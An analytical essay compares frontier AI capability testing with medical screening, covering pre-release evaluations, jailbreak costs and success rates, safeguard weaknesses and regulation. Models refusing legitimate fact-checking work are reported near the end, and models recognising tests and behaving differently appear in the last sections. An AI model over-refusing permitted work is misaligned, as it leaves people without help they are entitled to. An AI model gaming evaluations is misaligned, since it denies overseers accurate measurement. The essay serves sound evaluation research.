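Wilson and Jungner wrote their principles for diseases, but most of them also apply to AI if the model corresponds to the patient, a dangerous capability to the disease, and safeguards or a withheld release to treatment. The table applies the principles in groups and adds the later requirement that organisers plan a programme's evaluation from the start. The principle that people should find the test acceptable does not apply, because testing a model does not depend on its willingness to attend.

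| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Important problem | Met | Misuse could kill a great many people, even if it is unlikely |
| Known natural history | Not met | Nobody has followed a series of models from capability to harm |
| Detectable early stage | Partly met | Developers can act before release, but tests may notice a capability late |
| Suitable test | Partly met | Tests can justify precautions but are weak evidence that a model is safe |
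| Agreed policy on which models to restrict | Partly met | Developers publish thresholds, but each writes and interprets its own |
| Effective treatment | Partly met | The best safeguards stop most attempts, and the worst are cheap to bypass |
| Capacity to act | Partly met | Developers can act fast, but outside testers are few and have little time |
| Reasonable cost | Met | Even large trials cost only a few million dollars |
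| Continuous testing | Partly met | Outside groups retest safeguards after release, but only voluntarily |
| Evaluation planned from the outset | Not met | There is no agreed way to tell whether testing has prevented harm |

### An important problem with an unknown natural history

Like phenylketonuria, the misuse of AI can be an important problem even if serious cases are rare. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and the government institutes that test models in Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern. The case for AI testing rests on forecasts, however, whereas doctors had seen many children with brain damage from phenylketonuria before they screened for it.

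The natural history of a dangerous capability is the path by which a model's ability leads to someone's injury. Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. By this definition, step-by-step laboratory help matters a great deal if lack of skill stops most would-be attackers, and much less if they can't get the materials.

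Nobody has checked such paths against a series of real cases. Doctors know roughly how often untreated CIN3 becomes cervical cancer. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often unrestricted models that cross a threshold cause harm, so nobody can say how many restrictions amount to overdiagnosis. Cyberattacks are better understood than biological attacks, because investigators can reconstruct real break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face.

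### Is there a stage at which action still works?

The obvious time to act on a dangerous capability is before release. SecureBio, which tests models for biological misuse, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, three weeks before the launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of requests for help getting DNA past suppliers' safety checks. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, while previous models had refused them all. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request.

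The public was probably never exposed to this weakness, because every version with full safeguards refused the requests throughout. A perfect score on the same benchmark is weaker evidence of a lasting repair than one on new requests would be. Still, outsiders found a fault, and OpenAI corrected it before launch. Developers can also withhold a model altogether. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting run by the research nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic chose early this year not to release its latest Mythos model to the public.

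Most of the chance to act disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and alter it on their own computers. OpenAI tried to allow for this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* explains that OpenAI researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. Even this copy did worse than o3, which fell below OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk.

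Holding back one model may only delay the spread of its abilities. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A few months may be enough for software companies to fix many of the flaws a model can find, but it is very little time to develop a vaccine.

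Tests may also notice a capability too late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat the most severe danger that testers have detected as a lower bound on what a model can do. If the tests cover every level of danger equally thoroughly, their model gives a simple formula for the chance of noticing that an AI model has crossed a threshold:

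Chance of detection = 1 − e^(−r × d)

Suppose the chance that testers notice an AI model has crossed a danger threshold is 1 − e^(−rd), where d is how far the model's true ability has passed the threshold, r is how thoroughly the tests cover the range beyond it, and e is about 2.718. Suppose also that d grows by one unit every six months. If r is 2, testers have a 63% chance of noticing after three months and an 86% chance after six. If r is only 0.5, because few people have written tests for such severe dangers, the chances are 22% and 39%. At the moment of crossing, d is zero, so the chance of detection is also zero. A developer who relies on such tests should therefore set its warning threshold some way below the level of ability it considers dangerous.

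The formula assumes that tests never overestimate a danger. Benchmarks probably overestimate how much a model helps novices in a laboratory, so some real alarms will come early instead of late. Bova and colleagues also warn that competition may stop developers from acting even on a good estimate.

Acting before release also doesn't prevent harm during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

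### Why a negative result is weaker than a positive one

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of leading developers, describes three common ways to test a model. A developer can compare the model with one already judged safe, check whether it has the skills most attackers lack, or ask people to simulate much of an attack with and without the model's help.

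Comparing a new model with one already judged safe is quick, and can work well for a model like gpt-oss, which was weaker than one OpenAI had already assessed. But this comparison can't show that the most capable model yet built is safe, because every model already judged safe is weaker. For that model, the developer must show that attackers would still lack something important, or run a slow and expensive simulation.

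*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives a more general reason. An evaluation can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but it can't establish the upper limit of what the model can do.

### Are safeguards an effective treatment?

GovAI's August 2026 review, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, covers five measures: filtering the training data, training the model further to make it safer, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and evaluating it before release. Only the first four treat the problem, while evaluation helps developers choose among them.

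Safeguards have improved but are not secure. AISI published its first report on AI trends in December 2025. In its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government acknowledged that every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as reusable methods that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For Grok 4.5, it cost $58 to find universal jailbreaks in every field, and $24 in cybersecurity alone.

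A cost of $14,000 might deter a novice, but it would not stop the kind of well-funded team that Anthropic considers in its tests. The estimates also assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. But a safeguard that stops most novices does a lot of good if novices are the main danger, just as a cancer treatment can be worthwhile without curing every patient. FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found has a known defence already in use at another developer, which in screening terms means that an effective treatment exists but some developers don't provide it.

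The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes newer models. Attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November. For chemical weapons, the figures were 1.4% and 5.7%.

If each attempt has an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker who makes 25 attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. The real risk may be lower, because the developer may notice and close the account, and because one harmful answer provides far less than someone needs to build a weapon. In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November, about a quarter of the 4,508 participants got past a model's safeguards at least once.

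Nearly all these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. For open-weight models, one of the most promising measures is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that this worked on models of proteins and did little damage to their other abilities. But someone who trains the model further may be able to restore what the filter removed.

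Refusal rates are also a surrogate endpoint. They measure how a model responds to requests, and nobody has measured how many attacks safeguards prevent. A blocked attacker can try another model. If a safeguard stops 95% of attackers, but four in five of those then get the same help elsewhere, it prevents only 19% of the attacks. The remaining one in five corresponds to g in the net-benefit formula, the fraction of detected cases in which early action changes the outcome. For AI, g depends on other companies' safeguards as well as the developer's own, so Grok's weaker safeguards make Claude's less effective at preventing attacks.

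### Has anyone agreed what a result will trigger?

Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed "tripwires", capabilities that would commit a developer to act if a model turned out to have them. It paired these with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run. For example, testers might see whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. The Massachusetts laboratory trial was a step toward such a test.

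Developers have since adopted part of this idea. According to the Frontier Model Forum, their safety frameworks name the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. Some frameworks also specify the safeguards a developer must add when a model reaches such a capability, while others call for a second assessment with the safeguards in place. This is much better than deciding everything after seeing the result. But the thresholds use phrases such as "significantly help", and Anthropic's CB-2 decisions show that applying them takes a lot of judgement.

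American state laws make these promises legal duties but don't specify what they must contain. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that developers must publish reports on their models' capabilities, risk assessment results and any third-party evaluations.

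New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must then publish a report before they deploy a new frontier model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework and comply with it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the final text requires less than the version the legislature passed, after pressure from the technology industry.

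California and New York both require large developers to explain how they set their thresholds for catastrophic risk, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes. Neither state sets the thresholds, requires a particular test or specifies a test result that must block a release. A developer must therefore follow its own framework, but it can comply with the law even if that framework is weak.

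The European Union goes further. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they define levels of risk in advance and proceed only if the risk is acceptable. Developers still choose most of the criteria, though the Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

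Common standards are still only proposals. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a Frontier Model Forum plan to grade safeguard bypasses much as security experts grade software flaws. This would help developers agree on how serious a bypass is, but they would still have to agree on how to respond to each grade. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The US government had no such scale when it acted against Fable 5 in June.

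### Capacity, cost and what happens after release

Developers can withdraw a model from their own servers within hours, but capacity for independent testing is much more limited. SecureBio had four days to produce its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the unauthorised actions in its July tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was ready to resume most of its work only around October 1, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests.

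Money is less of an obstacle, since even the Massachusetts laboratory trial was cheap by the standards of a frontier AI company. But Wilson and Jungner counted the cost of treatment as well as testing, and treatment here includes refusals, which partly burden people with good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, recalls asking AI agents to fact-check his review of biosecurity tests. Nearly every model he tried refused some of the work, and he ended up doing it by hand.

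Wilson and Jungner's last principle, that screening should continue indefinitely, fits AI well because developers keep changing their safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology questions. The tests measure the share of hazardous questions that a model refuses, which corresponds to sensitivity, and the share of harmless or borderline questions that it answers, which corresponds to specificity.

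Between October 29 and November 5, the share of harmless questions that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37% to 57%, while it still refused about 99% of the hazardous ones. Anthropic had reduced false alarms with almost no increase in missed cases. By contrast, Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous questions fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. A test at launch could not have detected either change. However, these repeated tests are voluntary, and they measure a model's safeguards rather than its underlying abilities.

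Frontier AI testing is furthest from meeting the requirement for a plan to evaluate the testing itself. If every developer tests every model, no untested group will be left for comparison, as happens when a health service invites everybody for screening. The Belfer Center has made a small start by publishing nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack might happen. Before each release, developers could similarly record what they expect people to achieve with the model, then compare this with the misuse they later find.

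### Where the comparison with screening breaks down

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* compares testing AI with inspecting nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The comparison is useful for deciding who should inspect what, but it assumes that the hazard is fairly easy to measure. Inspectors can classify a nuclear facility largely by the radioactive material it holds, but testers are unsure what an AI model can do. *The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations* compares AI evaluations with tests of people and lists where that comparison fails. Medical screening is a better guide than either to the consequences of error, but it differs from AI testing in several ways that affect how much testing is worthwhile.

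A screening programme covers many people, so researchers can assign them at random and count deaths. A release decision concerns one model, and no one could ethically release half of a set of dangerous models to see what happened. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand, before anyone tests a model, the kind of proof that Cochrane and Holland wanted. Researchers can still randomise smaller questions, such as which volunteers get a model's help. Each error also matters more when the decision concerns one model. A programme that misses one cancer in ten can still save many lives, but a single missed model could cause a disaster that outweighs the benefit of nine correct warnings. This is a reason to test each model more and to be less confident in a clean result.

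A missed cancer harms the woman who had the mammogram, whereas a dangerous capability missed by an evaluation mostly harms people who had no say in the release. This is a reason to test more and to make testing compulsory. Ewart's strict standard of proof for screening protected healthy people whom doctors had approached uninvited. In AI, the developer exposes other people to a risk they did not ask for, so it is fairer to expect the developer to show that the risk is acceptable. *Certified Safe* (2024) explores a system in which developers would need approval before release, but stresses that the system's reliability depends on better evaluation methods. Users are still worse off when a test raises a false alarm, so the argument doesn't justify every restriction.

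A developer profits from a clean result, whereas a patient has no reason to want a test that misses cancer. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that build and sell AI play a large part in designing its evaluations, and that evaluations also serve as marketing. Developers' stake in the results is a reason for more tests by outsiders, though not necessarily for more tests overall.

AI models also change much faster than diseases. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the pace has quickened. If AI testers miss a capability, they may not get to test again before it is in use, whereas doctors can repeat a smear test. AI testers need to test often, but they have less reason to spend years on a single trial, because few people would still be using the tested models when it ended.

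Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes repeating an imperfect test, the usual remedy, less effective. If three tests each miss 40% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, all three will miss only 6.4%. If they all miss the same models because those models recognise all three tests, the figure stays at 40%. More tests of the same kind would then create false confidence while catching few, if any, more dangerous models.

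Testers have some advantages over doctors, since they can run identical copies of a model thousands of times and examine its internal workings. *The Human Substitution Test* gives both as reasons why testing AI may be easier than testing people, but doubts that inspecting a model's internals will be reliable, because people have learned to defeat lie detectors. The best response to a model that can recognise tests is therefore to combine methods that are unlikely to fail together, including monitoring what the model does after release.
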